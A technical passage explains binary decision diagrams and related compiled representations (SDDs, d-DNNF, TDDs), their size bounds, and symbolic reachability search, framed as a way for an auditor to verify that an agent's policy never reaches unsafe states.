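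Later versions of the bound use *pathwidth*, a number that is small if a graph looks roughly like a line. *Connecting Knowledge Compilation Classes and Width Parameters* (2018) cites a proof that a circuit of pathwidth k has a diagram with at most 2^((k+2) × 2^(k+2)) nodes at each level, which is already 2^64 when k is 2. *Treewidth* similarly measures how closely a graph resembles a tree. Kučera and Martinek (2026) study sets that a formula in a certain logic picks out from a graph. They prove that if the pathwidth and the formula are fixed, the size of the binary decision diagram grows only linearly. For fixed treewidth, they prove a linear bound for sentential decision diagrams, a more general form.

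Ferrara, Pan and Vardi (2005) prove in *Treewidth in Verification* that a formula made of a list of conditions has a diagram of polynomial size if its treewidth is bounded. A transition relation of this form can therefore have a small diagram. This is promising for world models with many parts, because each part often interacts with only a few others.

The bound does not carry over to the reachable set. Each step of the search uses existential quantification, which Ferrara, Pan and Vardi show can destroy the property that kept the diagram small. Chaining several steps together can destroy it too. For example, each cell in a row might have a next value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The graph for one step is a narrow strip, but stacking many steps gives a grid, whose treewidth grows with its shorter side. Ferrara, Pan and Vardi conclude that limits on how the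 components communicate are realistic but have "rather meager" computational advantages.

Bollig constructs a system in which a simple transition relation produces a complicated reachable set. We can picture it as a robot that rearranges n different boxes on a shelf with n places, and can only swap neighbouring boxes. For each place and each box, one variable records whether the box is in that place. With the current and next variables interleaved, the transition relation has a diagram of O(n⁴) nodes. Repeated swaps can produce any arrangement of the boxes, so the reachable set contains all n! arrangements. Under any variable ordering, the number of nodes in this set's diagram grows at least as fast as 2^n/√n.

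If the diagram tests the places one after another, it soon becomes too large to build as boxes are added, although it is still much smaller than a list of all the arrangements. No box may appear twice, so halfway along the shelf the rest of the lookup depends on which boxes have already appeared. Each possible set of boxes in the first half leaves a different function to represent, and there are 184,756 such sets for 20 boxes and about 138 billion for 40.

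Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010), in *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*, prove that in the worst case the diagrams grow faster than any polynomial, whatever the variable ordering, and that the same is true of several more powerful data structures. Their proof relies on a standard assumption about complexity classes. If the diagrams always stayed small, an analyst could build one for a given system and property, then use it to check any proposed starting state quickly. They show that this check remains hard even after unlimited preparation, as long as the preparation must produce something of polynomial size.

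Complicated steps can also produce a simple reachable set. If every state is reachable, for example, the diagram is just the end point "yes". A narrow transition relation is therefore a good reason to try the method, but the auditor has to compute the reachable set to find out how large its diagram is.

### Planning problems that count and planning problems that arrange

Planning researchers have worked out the sizes for several standard test problems. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries n balls from one room to another. With empty grippers, there are 2 places for the robot and 2^n ways to distribute the balls. Adding the states in which it holds one or two balls gives

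2^(n+1) + n × 2^(n+1) + n(n − 1) × 2^(n−1)

reachable states. For 42 balls, that is about 4.2 × 10^15.

The diagrams grow only polynomially with the number of balls, n. Edelkamp and Kissmann's 2008 analysis divides the search into layers, one for each number of steps from the start, and considers the states that lie on a shortest plan. When the grippers are empty, such a layer contains all the states with a certain number of balls in the second room. The diagram only has to count those balls, which takes at most on the order of n² nodes. Including balls in the grippers multiplies this by at most about n², and the number of layers is proportional to n, so all the layers together need O(n⁵) nodes. In the 42-ball run that Edelkamp and Kissmann plot, the diagrams stay below 400,000 nodes.

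An auditor needs all reachable states, including those no sensible plan would visit. In Gripper this set is easy to store because any ball the robot isn't holding can be in either room. Once a lookup has read what the grippers hold, it can therefore check each remaining ball separately.

Sliding-tile puzzles behave very differently. In the 15-puzzle, the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 frame with one empty cell. Half of all arrangements, about 10.5 trillion, are reachable. This set poses the same difficulty as the boxes on the shelf. Edelkamp and Kissmann cite a proof by Hung that the diagram for all arrangements of N items has more than about 2^(N/2) nodes under every ordering. With 16 cells this bound is only 256 nodes, which is too low to rule out a small diagram. But Edelkamp and Kissmann's own search of the 15-puzzle could not finish in 16 gigabytes of memory, although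 Korf and Schultze had already generated all the states one by one and stored them on disk. A single state fits into 60 bits and a node takes about 20 bytes, so a diagram saves memory only if it has fewer than three nodes for every eight states.

Blocksworld, in which a robot stacks labelled blocks into towers, has the same problem, because a full tower is an arrangement of the blocks. Edelkamp and Kissmann solved tasks with up to 9 blocks by searching forwards from the start, and up to 15 by searching from both the start and the goal. Searching from both ends helps a planner more than an auditor, since it can stop when the two searches meet, before either has found all the states it could reach.

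As a rule of thumb, decision diagrams are smaller when a model counts objects than when it tracks their permutations. For a laboratory robot, the diagram could be much smaller if the model records how many vials are in a rack rather than which vial is in which slot. This simpler model is enough if the safety property concerns only the number of vials and the robot treats them all alike.

### Connect Four

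Connect Four doesn't clearly belong to either category. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows, and each disc falls to the lowest free cell of its column. The game ends when a player wins by getting four discs in a line.

Allis estimated in 1988 that Connect Four has about 7 × 10^13 possible positions. Edelkamp and Kissmann computed the exact number, 4,531,985,219,092, with binary decision diagrams in about 15 hours. John Tromp later obtained the same number with a program that searched the positions explicitly, which took about 10,000 hours. These were separate projects, so the difference in running time is not a controlled comparison of the two methods. Their agreement still supports the count, because two programs that work so differently are unlikely to share an error.

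Edelkamp and Kissmann (2011) explain why the diagrams worked well and what limits them. They use two bits for each cell, to record whether it is empty, red or yellow, and one bit for whose turn it is, for a total of 85 bits on the standard board.

Suppose first that play continues after someone has won. Let n be the number of cells and l the number of discs on the board. A position with l discs is then reachable exactly if it has the right number of red discs, the right number of yellow discs, and no disc above an empty cell. Each of the first two conditions only requires counting, so its diagram has O(ln) nodes. The diagram for the third has at most two nodes per cell, or O(n) in total, if the variables are ordered column by column. The diagram for all three conditions together is at most as large as the product of these sizes, O(l²n³). Since l is at most n, the diagram for each number of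 discs has O(n⁵) nodes.

The rule that ends the game is much harder to store. Edelkamp and Kissmann prove that its diagram grows exponentially with the shorter side of the board, whatever the ordering. They begin with a simpler rule, under which the game ends when any two neighbouring cells are occupied:

1. Take any ordering and cut it in the middle, so that half of the cells come early and half come late. On a board with w columns and h rows, the number of neighbouring pairs with one early and one late cell is at least proportional to the shorter side, min(w, h).
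2. Choose some of these pairs so that no two share a cell. Each choice rules out at most six other pairs, so at least a seventh of them can stay.
3. Declare all other cells empty. Fixing variables never makes a diagram larger.

The remaining rule is true when both cells of at least one pair are occupied. This is the function for the automatic doors with a bad ordering, because one cell of every pair comes before the cut and the other after it. Its diagram therefore has at least on the order of 2^(min(w,h)/7) nodes. The proof extends from two cells to four by colouring the board in two colours so that every horizontal or vertical line of four has two cells of each. Declaring all the cells of one colour occupied then reduces the rule for four to the rule for two.

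On the real board the shorter side is 6, and 2^(6/7) is less than 2, so the proof describes how the diagrams grow on ever larger boards but gives no useful bound for the game that people play. Measurements show that the stopping rule adds time and nodes on the real board as well. On a newer computer, the full search took 4 hours and 48 minutes, and ignoring the rule cut this to 11 minutes. The search without the rule reached more positions, since play continued after a win, but they needed fewer nodes.

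An auditor can sometimes use this effect, because if every state in the larger set is safe, so is every state in the real game. For example, an auditor can use the 11-minute computation to show that no disc ever floats above an empty cell, but not that the two players never both have four in a line, because that depends on the game stopping at the first win.

The exponential bound applies to the diagram for the stopping rule, in an encoding with separate bits for each cell. Edelkamp and Kissmann believed that it would hold for any other encoding, but did not prove it. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes their result as a bound on the diagrams for all positions, which is more than the theorem covers. The diagram for the reachable positions need not be large just because the one for the stopping rule is, and a program can avoid building the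 stopping rule's diagram. Böck's program does so by subtracting the board's 69 winning lines one at a time to remove finished games.

Böck also changed the encoding to use one bit per cell and one extra row, which reduced it from 85 bits to 50. The highest 1 in each column marks the lowest free cell. Every cell below it holds a disc, with 1 for the first player and 0 for the second. The extra row leaves space for the marker when a column is full.

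With the old encoding, Böck needed 95,124,612 nodes to store all the reachable positions in one diagram. Edelkamp and Kissmann had reported 84,088,763, and he suspects they used a slightly different variable ordering. The new encoding needed 59,853,336 nodes, or one for about 76,000 positions, and cut the computing time from 3 hours 34 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes. However, it performs poorly on boards with many rows.

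He then solved the game completely by working backwards from the full boards and classifying every position as won, drawn or lost. This took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 gigabytes of memory, which was too little for the old encoding. In 2014, Edelkamp and colleagues had estimated that combining explicit and symbolic search would take 93 days on a machine with 192 gigabytes.

The solution takes up 89.6 gigabytes on disk. Its largest layer, which covers positions with 27 discs, has 1.1 billion nodes and takes up 10.2 gigabytes, or about nine bytes per node. At that rate, the diagram of all reachable positions would take up roughly 0.6 gigabytes. Recording who wins from each position therefore takes about 160 times as much space as recording which positions can occur.

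## Other compiled representations and what each gives up

Some sets, such as all arrangements of boxes on a shelf, have no small binary decision diagram under any variable ordering. Many other compressed forms exist, and some are exponentially smaller on certain sets. An auditor can use a smaller form only if a program can perform five operations on it: intersection, removal of variables and union for each round of the search, an equality test to tell when the search has finished, and an emptiness test for the safety check.

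*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis 2011, first published in 2002) compares more than a dozen forms by their size and by the operations that run in polynomial time. No form does well on everything. To see why, suppose a form could store the set of states that satisfy a condition with three alternatives, such as "door 1 is open, or door 2 is closed, or door 3 is open", and a program could intersect any number of these sets and test the result for emptiness in polynomial time. The program could then decide whether any list of such conditions has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem. BDDs guarantee polynomial time only for combining two sets and for removing one variable, so a long chain of these steps can still take exponential time.

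Even a list of partial descriptions supports four of the five operations. The robot's set V, for example, is

((not r) and (not h)) or (r and h) or (r and d).

Logicians call this *disjunctive normal form* (DNF). A program forms a union by joining two lists, and an intersection by combining each entry of one list with each entry of the other and discarding contradictions. It removes a variable by deleting it from each entry, and the set is empty exactly when no entries are left. Darwiche and Marquis note that DNF is one of the few forms from which a program can remove any number of variables in polynomial time. They suggest that such a form might suit planning programs, which depend heavily on this operation, better than BDDs do. But DNF has no polynomial-time equality test unless P = NP, so a program might not be able to detect when its search has finished. The lists can also become very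 long. The set of 100-bit states with an odd number of 1s needs 2^99 entries, while its BDD has 201 nodes.

### Changing the branches or the end points

Three relatives of the BDD keep its fixed variable ordering but differ from it in other ways. All three are canonical and support all five operations in polynomial time.

*Zero-suppressed* diagrams, which Shin-ichi Minato introduced in 1993, suit sparse sets, where most variables in each state are 0. A BDD drops a test if both branches lead to the same node. A zero-suppressed diagram instead drops a test if its 1-branch leads to "no", so any variable that a path skips must be 0. Suppose a warehouse model has 100 cells, each with a variable that is 1 if the robot is there. The set containing only the state "robot in cell 7" takes one decision node in a zero-suppressed diagram and 100 in a BDD. The set of all 100 positions takes 100 nodes instead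 of 199.

Zero-suppressed diagrams are larger than BDDs when variables are free to take either value. The set of all 2^100 combinations of 100 variables needs 100 decision nodes in a zero-suppressed diagram and none in a BDD. For n variables, the sizes of the two forms never differ by much more than a factor of n, because restoring the tests that one form omits adds at most about n nodes for each existing node. If a set's BDD grows exponentially, its zero-suppressed diagram therefore does too.

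A node in a *multi-valued* diagram has one branch for each value of its variable. The battery gauge from 0 to 100 becomes one variable with 101 values instead of seven bits, which also removes the 27 bit patterns that match no battery level. "The battery is at 20 or more" then takes one node, although that node stores 101 pointers.

*Using Decision Diagrams to Compactly Represent the State Space for Explicit Model Checking* (2020) describes a hybrid method that stores the visited states of an ordinary one-by-one search in a multi-valued decision diagram instead of a table. Adding single states to a diagram is slow, so the search first collects them in a decision tree, which is faster to extend but takes more memory. When the tree exceeds a preset limit, the search merges the tree's equivalent nodes and adds the result to the main diagram by union. The method saves memory and needs only a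 program that computes the next states, not a compressed transition relation, but it still has to visit every state.

*Multi-terminal* diagrams have numbers at their end points. For the laboratory robot, such a diagram could record how many steps it takes to reach each state: 0 for 000, 1 for 001, 2 for 101, 3 for 111, 4 for 110, and infinity for the other three. With the variables in the order r, h, d, the diagram has six decision nodes and six end points. Replacing the finite numbers with "yes" and infinity with "no" gives V again. Programs can add or multiply two of these diagrams in the same way as they form an intersection, which makes the diagrams useful for probabilities. But each different number needs its own end point, so a function that reads 20 bits as a binary number needs 1,048,576 end points.

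### Circuits without an ordering

Larger savings require giving up the ordering. A BDD is a special kind of circuit, because each node stands for "((not x) and f0) or (x and f1)". Two properties of this formula make BDDs easy to analyse:

- The inputs of each "and" have no variables in common. Such a circuit is *decomposable*.
- No state satisfies two inputs of the same "or". Such a circuit is *deterministic*.

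A *deterministic decomposable circuit*, or d-DNNF, needs only these two properties, with "not" applied to nothing but single variables. V has the circuit

((not r) and (not h)) or (r and (h or ((not h) and d))).

The simpler "h or d" would not be deterministic, because h and d can both be 1.

A program tests for emptiness by working upwards from the variables. An "and" has a solution if each of its inputs has one, because solutions over different variables can't conflict. Counting solutions is just as easy. The program multiplies at each "and", adds at each "or", and doubles for each variable that a branch leaves free. For V, the first half gives 2, since the door can be open or closed, and the second half gives 2 + 1 = 3, for a total of five states.

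Darwiche and Marquis show that every BDD is a d-DNNF and that d-DNNFs can be much smaller. They also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can form unions or intersections of d-DNNFs, or even remove one variable. Joining two circuits with "or" breaks determinism if the sets overlap, and joining them with "and" breaks decomposability if they share variables. A d-DNNF is therefore a poor choice for running the search, though an auditor could use it to answer questions about a finished set of states.

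It is less clear whether equality can be tested in polynomial time, and no such test that avoids random choices appears to be known. Darwiche and Marquis reported only a randomised test and left the question open. Van den Broeck and Darwiche (2014), in *On the Role of Canonicity in Bottom-up Knowledge Compilation*, still marked it as open. Bollig and Buttkus (2018) write that determinism allows polynomial-time equivalence testing. If they mean the randomised test, this agrees with the earlier papers.

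The randomised test turns circuits into arithmetic. A program replaces "not x" with 1 − x, "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition. Two d-DNNFs for the same set then compute the same polynomial, so they agree whatever numbers the program puts in. At r = 2, h = 3 and d = 5, the circuit for V gives

(−1)(−2) + 2(3 + (−2)(5)) = −12.

A circuit for V that tests the door first looks different but also gives −12. The laboratory's permitted set, "r or ((not r) and (not h))", gives 4, so it is a different set. Different sets can give the same number by chance. If the program picks random numbers and calculates modulo a prime p, the probability of this is at most n/p for n variables. With 100 variables and a prime near 2^61, that limit is about 4 × 10^-17.

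The test and the count both rely on determinism, which is hard to confirm. Capelli, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A canonical generalization of OBDD* that deciding whether a given "or" in a decomposable circuit is deterministic is coNP-complete. If a developer sent a circuit for V that used "h or d", the usual method would count six states instead of five. An auditor who receives a d-DNNF from a developer can trust the emptiness test, which needs only decomposability, but should ask how the developer ensured determinism.

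Some operations become easier if all circuits split the variables in the same way. A *variable tree* has one variable at each leaf and divides the variables into a left and a right group at each branching point. In a *structured* d-DNNF, every "and" follows one of these divisions. A program can then intersect two circuits on the same tree in polynomial time. It can also test equality by counting members, because two sets are equal exactly when each has as many members as their intersection. However, Vinall-Smeeth (*Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed under Negation*, 2024) proved that structured d-DNNFs do not support complement, union or the removal of a variable in polynomial time.

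### Sentential decision diagrams

A BDD splits a set on one variable at a time. A *sentential decision diagram* (SDD), which Adnan Darwiche introduced in 2011, splits it on a group of variables. Suppose we separate the robot's r and h from d. If r and h are 00 or 11, the door can be in either position. If they are 10, the door must be open, and if they are 01, the state is not in V. An SDD groups the combinations that leave the same question about the door:

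V = ((r equals h) and yes) or ((r and (not h)) and d) or (((not r) and h) and no).

The conditions on r and h cover every case and never overlap. Each condition is a smaller SDD, and so is each remainder ("yes", "d" and "no" in the example). A variable tree determines the groups. If every left-hand group contains only one variable, the SDD is a BDD.

An SDD is *compressed* if no two branches of a node have the same remainder. For instance, listing 00 and 11 as separate branches would make the SDD for V uncompressed. Van den Broeck and Darwiche explain that each set has exactly one compressed SDD for a given tree, once some trivial nodes are also removed.

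Bova (2016), in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, proved that SDDs can be exponentially smaller than BDDs. His proof uses the *hidden weighted bit* function, which takes n bits and returns the i-th bit, where i is the number of 1s among them, or returns 0 if there are no 1s. For example, 0110 and 1010 each have two 1s, so the function returns the second bit, which is 1 for 0110 and 0 for 1010.

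Bryant had already shown that this function's BDD grows exponentially under every ordering. Halfway through a lookup, the final count could still point to many of the bits already read, so the diagram has to keep a great many combinations of them apart. An SDD can avoid this by splitting on all n bits at once:

1. Divide the states into 2n cases. There is one case for no 1s and one for all 1s. For each count i in between, there is one case in which the i-th bit is 1 and another in which it is 0.
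2. Each case only requires counting the 1s and checking one bit, so its BDD has size O(n²) under any ordering.
3. The cases cover all states without overlapping, so they can be the conditions of a single SDD node. The remainder is "yes" if the i-th bit is 1 and "no" otherwise. The total size is O(n³).

This SDD is not compressed, because n branches end in "yes" and n in "no". Merging the "yes" branches would produce one condition equivalent to the original function, and on Bova's tree this condition is a BDD of exponential size. (Bova adds a variable that doesn't affect the function, because the variable tree needs something on its right-hand side.)

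He therefore changes the function by adding variables y0 to yn. For each count i, he replaces "yes" with yi and "no" with "not yi". All 2n remainders now differ, so the SDD is compressed and still has size O(n³). Setting all the new variables to 1 gives the hidden weighted bit function again. Fixing variables never enlarges a BDD, so the BDD for the new function must also be exponentially large.

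### What canonicity costs in an SDD

A reduced BDD is the smallest BDD for its set and variable ordering. But Bova's first construction shows that the compressed SDD can be exponentially larger than another SDD for the same set and tree.

Combining two compressed SDDs can also cause a blow-up. Van den Broeck and Darwiche construct a compressed SDD of size O(n) whose intersection with the condition "w is 1" has a compressed SDD of size at least on the order of 2^n. Some branches of the original SDD have the remainders "w or z1", "w or z2" and so on. These remainders are all different, but fixing w at 1 makes them all "yes". The program then has to merge the conditions of these branches into a single condition, which has no small compressed SDD on that tree. Union, fixing a variable and removing a variable can all cause the same problem.

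Leaving SDDs uncompressed avoids this, because a program can then combine any two in time proportional to the product of their sizes. But Van den Broeck and Darwiche found that uncompressed SDDs worked worse when they built SDDs for 30 standard circuits. Without compression, they could not complete ten of the 30, often because the program ran out of its 4 gigabytes of memory. For one circuit they did complete, the uncompressed SDD had size 9,201,336 and took 109 seconds, while the compressed one had size 890 and took 0.01 seconds.

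They attribute this to canonicity. If equal sets always have the same address, the program recognises work it has already done. Without canonicity, the same set can appear in many different forms, and the program can end up combining each form separately. The limit for one combination is little help in predicting the effect of hundreds in a row, because each result can be as large as the product of its two inputs.

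Canonicity also reduces the search for a small SDD to a search for a good tree, because each tree gives exactly one compressed SDD, as Choi and Darwiche explain in *Dynamic Minimization of Sentential Decision Diagrams*. In Van den Broeck and Darwiche's experiments, changing the tree during construction reduced one SDD's size from 668,531 to 3,056 and the time to build it from 263 seconds to less than one.

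### Model checking with SDDs

*Data structures for quantum circuit verification and how to compare them* (Vinkhuijzen, 2025) reports joint work with Alfons Laarman that tested SDDs on computing reachable states. The 707 benchmarks were 293 models in the DVE language, 357 Petri nets and 57 models in Promela. Each run had a limit of ten minutes.

On the benchmarks that both methods solved, the SDD was smaller in 75% of cases, by an average factor of 7.9. But BDDs were faster on 82% of the benchmarks, by an average factor of 2.7. The memory savings appeared mainly on the harder problems, and Vinkhuijzen concludes that SDDs make it possible to solve larger problems. The two methods used different software packages, so the running times partly reflect the quality of the software.

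The results also depend on how the program chooses the tree. Vinkhuijzen first builds a small tree with one leaf for each variable of the model. The program then rearranges this tree to reduce the total distance, summed over all actions, between the variables each action reads and those it changes. Then it replaces each leaf with a tree for the variable's 16 bits and their next-state copies. In one version, each bit shares a parent with its copy, much as BDD programs put the two next to each other in the ordering.

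Union and intersection of SDDs were relatively fast despite their exponential worst case, but removing variables, which a search does in every round, could be a bottleneck. For an auditor, SDDs are therefore mainly worth trying when a BDD search runs out of memory rather than time.

### Tree decision diagrams

Capelli and colleagues propose *tree decision diagrams* (TDDs), which combine a variable tree with guarantees similar to those of BDDs. A TDD has a set of nodes for each position in the tree. At a leaf, the nodes stand for the possible values of one variable. At any other position, each node has a list of pairs, each with one node from the left child and one from the right. A state satisfies the node if, for some pair in the list, its left part satisfies the first member and its right part satisfies the second. Each pair may appear in only one node's list.

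For the robot's set V, we can again separate r and h from d. Two nodes are needed for r and h:

- E has the pairs (r, h) and (not r, not h).
- F has the pair (r, not h).

The root has the pairs (E, d), (E, not d) and (F, d). A lookup works from the leaves upwards. For 110, the values of r and h lead to E, and the root's list contains (E, not d), so the state is in V. For 011, the pair (not r, h) is in neither E's list nor F's, so the state is not in V.

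The *width* k is the largest number of nodes at any position, and the size is the total number of pairs. A tree over |X| variables has fewer than 2|X| positions, each with at most k² pairs, so the size is at most 2|X|k². The TDD for V has width 2 and size 6, below the bound of 24.

The rule that no two nodes share a pair is easy to check, unlike determinism in a d-DNNF. An auditor who receives a TDD from a developer can confirm in polynomial time that it is valid and then rely on its counts.

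Merging nodes that the level above uses in exactly the same way reduces a TDD to the unique smallest one for the tree. At each position, the number of nodes equals the number of different functions that can remain after fixing the variables below it, not counting the function that is always "no". This is the tree version of the rule for counting BDD nodes.

Merging nodes can make compressed SDDs grow very large, because merging two conditions means computing their union, which may be large. In a TDD, merging only joins two lists of pairs, so a program can intersect two TDDs on the same tree and reduce the result to its canonical form in polynomial time. Complement, union and removing one variable also take polynomial time. Removing many variables can take more than polynomial time, as with BDDs.

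TDDs are small for formulas with a tree-like structure. Capelli and colleagues prove that a formula that joins "or" clauses with "and" has a TDD of width at most 2^k if its treewidth is k. With 100 variables and a treewidth of 5, the width is at most 32 and the size at most 204,800. Igor Razgon found formulas with n variables and treewidth proportional to log n whose BDDs need at least n^(c log n) nodes for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial. The same formulas have TDDs of polynomial size. It is still unknown whether TDDs can be exponentially smaller than BDDs.

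As with BDDs, a bound of this kind on the transition relation does not carry over to the reachable set. TDDs are also much larger than SDDs for some functions, such as the hidden weighted bit function, which needs a TDD of exponential size on every tree. Any TDD can be turned into an SDD of at most about the square of its size, but the SDD may need a different tree and may not be compressed.

Capelli and colleagues report no experiments. They leave a working implementation and a comparison with BDD and SDD software to future work. They add that TDDs may need a more flexible definition to compete in practice.

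### Comparing the forms

In the table, "yes" means the operation takes polynomial time when both inputs use the same variable ordering or tree, and an asterisk marks results that also assume P ≠ NP. A developer and an auditor who build their diagrams separately may use different orderings. Darwiche and Marquis show that a program can still test two BDDs with different orderings for equality in polynomial time. Testing whether one set is a subset of the other takes more than polynomial time unless P = NP, so the auditor may have to rebuild one of the diagrams before checking that the agent stays within the permitted set.

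| Form | Union of two sets | Intersection of two sets | Removing one variable | Emptiness | Equality | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | exponential size for some sets under every ordering |
| Zero-suppressed diagram | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | extra nodes for free variables |
| Multi-valued diagram | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | a pointer for every value in each node |
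| Multi-terminal diagram | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | an end point for every number |
| DNF | yes | yes | yes | yes | no* | often very long |
| d-DNNF | no* | no* | no* | yes | open; randomised test | determinism hard to check |
| Structured d-DNNF | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no efficient union |
| SDD, uncompressed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | not canonical; much larger in experiments |
| SDD, compressed | no | no | no | yes | yes | a single step can cause exponential growth |
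| TDD | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no published experiments |

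## Computing the set of reachable states

To find every state an agent can reach, a program starts with the diagram for the starting states and repeatedly adds all states that are one step away. Each round processes the whole set at once, even if it contains 10^20 states. Before the first round, the program must translate the agent's actions into Boolean functions to represent the transition relation as a diagram.

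### From actions to a transition relation

In the laboratory robot's transition relation, r, h and d describe the current state, and r′, h′ and d′ describe the next one. Torralba (2019), in *Alternatives to Explicit State Space Search*, builds the function for an action from its precondition, its effect and a condition that all other variables keep their values. To enter the lab, for example, the robot must be outside with the door open, and it ends up inside:

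T_enter = (not r) and d and r′ and (h′ = h) and (d′ = d).

The last two conditions are easy to forget. Without "h′ = h", a vial could appear in the robot's gripper as it went through the door, which could cause false alarms.

Joining the functions for all actions with "or" gives the transition relation of the world model. For the closed-loop system, the program first restricts each action to the states in which the policy chooses it:

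T_π = ⋁_a (π_a ∧ T_a),

where π_a is true in the states where the policy chooses action a, and ⋁ joins the results for all actions with "or". T_enter on its own contains two pairs, one starting from 001 and one from 011. The robot's policy chooses "enter" only in 001, so "π_enter and T_enter" contains only the pair (001, 101).

This formula can make an unsafe policy appear safe. If the policy chooses an action whose precondition is false, T_π contains no pair for that state, and every run in the model that reaches the state ends there. Suppose a faulty policy chose "enter" in 000, where the door is closed. The reachable set would contain only 000 and the check would report "safe", although a real robot might drive into the door. Burch and colleagues define their models so that every state has a next state, which rules out such dead ends. An auditor can test for dead ends by removing the next-state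 variables from T_π, which leaves the set of states that have a successor, and checking that the reachable set is a subset of it.

### One step for a whole set

The image of a set S contains all states that are one step away from S. In symbols,

image(S) = (∃x. S(x) ∧ T_π(x, x′)), with x′ renamed to x,

where x stands for all the current variables and x′ for their next-state copies. A program computes it in three operations:

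1. Intersect S with T_π, which leaves the pairs whose first state is in S.
2. Remove the current variables by existential quantification, which leaves only the next states.
3. Rename the next-state variables, so that the result is again a set of ordinary states.

For example, let S be "(not r) and (not h)", which contains 000 and 001. The intersection leaves the pairs (000, 001) and (001, 101). Removing r, h and d leaves "(not h′) and d′", and renaming gives "(not h) and d", so the program finds both next states, 001 and 101, without handling either one separately.

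### Repeating until nothing changes

The full procedure keeps a set R of the states found so far:

1. Set R to the starting states.
2. Compute the image of R and add it to R by union.
3. If R has changed, repeat the previous step. If it has not, R is the reachable set.
4. Intersect R with the unsafe set. The policy is safe exactly if the result is empty.

For the robot, this takes five rounds:

| Round | New state | R after the round | Decision nodes |
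|---|---|---|---|
| start | 000 | (not r) and (not h) and (not d) | 3 |
| 1 | 001 | (not r) and (not h) | 2 |
| 2 | 101 | (not h) and ((not r) or d) | 4 |
| 3 | 111 | ((not r) and (not h)) or (r and d) | 3 |
| 4 | 110 | ((not r) and (not h)) or (r and (h or d)) | 4 |
| 5 | none | unchanged | 4 |

The set gains a state in each of the first four rounds, but its diagram shrinks in two of them. The program stops after the fifth round, when R equals the set V, which does not contain 011.

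R contains only reachable states, because the program added each one as the next state of a state it had already reached. R also contains every reachable state. Every run starts in R, so a run that left R would have to step from a state in R to a state outside it. That outside state would be in the image of R, but in the last round the program found no states in the image that were not already in R. The procedure always ends, because there are only finitely many states and each round except the last adds at least one.

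The same search finds plans if we replace the unsafe set with a set of goal states. Hölldobler and Störr, in *BDD-based Reasoning in the Fluent Calculus*, warn that with several starting states, the plan may work from only one of them. This is a defect in a planner, but it is enough for an auditor, because a policy is unsafe if even one starting state leads to a violation.

### Recovering a path to an unsafe state

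A program can also look for unsafe states after every round and stop as soon as it finds one. Suppose the robot may take any action whose precondition is true, including "leave". The rounds then produce these new states:

| Round | New states |
|---|---|
| start | 000 |
| 1 | 001 |
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 100, 111 |
| 4 | 110, 011 (unsafe) |

The program now knows that the robot can reach 011, but not how. To find out, it works backwards with the *pre-image*, the set of all states from which one step leads into a given set. It computes this in the same way as the image, except that it removes the next-state variables instead of the current ones. At each step, it keeps only predecessors that were new in the round before:

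- The robot can get to 011 from 111 by leaving or from 010 by opening the door. Only 111 was new in round 3.
- It can get to 111 from 101, 110 or 011. Only 101 was new in round 2.
- It can get to 101 from 001 or 100. Only 001 was new in round 1.
- It can get to 001 from 000 or 101, and 000 is the starting state.

Without the stored rounds, the program might have stepped back from 011 to 010, which the robot can reach only after it has been in 011.

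This gives the states on the path but not the actions. The planner in *On the Implementation of MIPS* (Edelkamp and Helmert, 2000) finds the actions by trying every one on each pair of consecutive states. In this example, the actions are open, enter, take and leave. No violation can be shorter, because an earlier round would have found it. An auditor can check these four steps against the model by hand, without trusting the software that found them.

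The program has to keep a diagram for each round to do this. Hölldobler and Störr found that the backward pass took little computation compared with the search itself.

### Where the time and memory go

The transition relation needs twice as many variables as a set of states, so its diagram can be much larger. For the robot, with the ordering r, r′, h, h′, d, d′, T_π has 17 decision nodes, while V has four. Two copies are enough for a run of any length, though, because the program reuses them in every round. (Some solver-based methods, which search for a violation without building the reachable set, use a new copy for each time step.)

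Shortening the description of a state therefore saves variables twice. Edelkamp and Helmert's planner searches for sets of facts of which exactly one is true at a time and encodes each set together. For example, if a robot is always in exactly one of 100 rooms, seven bits can replace 100 yes/no variables. The order of the variables also affects the size of the diagram. Hölldobler and Störr compared sorting the variables by name with grouping them by the object they describe. Grouping cut the transition relation from 217,409 nodes to 3,087 for a Gripper problem with 20 balls, and from 206,995 to 23,373 for Blocksworld with eight blocks. In a third problem, however, the diagram grew from 25,633 nodes to 38,367.

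Computing an image may run out of memory even if the transition relation fits. Edelkamp and Helmert warn that the intermediate diagrams can be larger "by magnitudes" than those for the sets before and after the computation. Software packages reduce this problem with the *relational product*, an operation that removes variables while it forms the intersection, so it never builds the diagram for the whole intersection. The largest intermediate diagram still determines whether a check finishes, even when the final diagram is small.

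The number of rounds separately affects how long the computation takes. Burch and colleagues note that this number grows in proportion to the length of the shortest path to the state farthest from the start. Suppose an agent has a 20-bit counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each step until it reaches its maximum. Every value of the counter is reachable, so the final diagram is just the end point "yes", but the program needs 1,048,575 rounds to build it.

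*Iterative squaring* can reduce the number of rounds. The program builds the set of pairs of states in which the second is reachable from the first, rather than a set of single states. Once it has all pairs at most four steps apart, it can join this relation to itself to get all pairs at most eight steps apart. For the counter, 21 rounds cover every pair, and one more confirms that nothing changes. The final relation is "the second number is larger than the first", which has a small diagram. Burch and colleagues found that in many other cases the diagrams for such relations are impractically large. If neither the policy nor the safety property depends on the counter, it's simpler to leave the counter out of the model.

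In their main experiment, Burch and colleagues kept the diagrams and running time manageable while checking simple processor pipelines, which read two numbers from a set of four registers, combine them and write back the result. With 12-bit registers, a pipeline has about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. For an 8-bit version, the transition relation had 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The transition relation grew only linearly with the width of the registers, because the variables for each bit position were adjacent and only a fixed number of signals passed from one position to the next. Burch and colleagues expected that adding a multiplication would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable.

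### Splitting the transition relation

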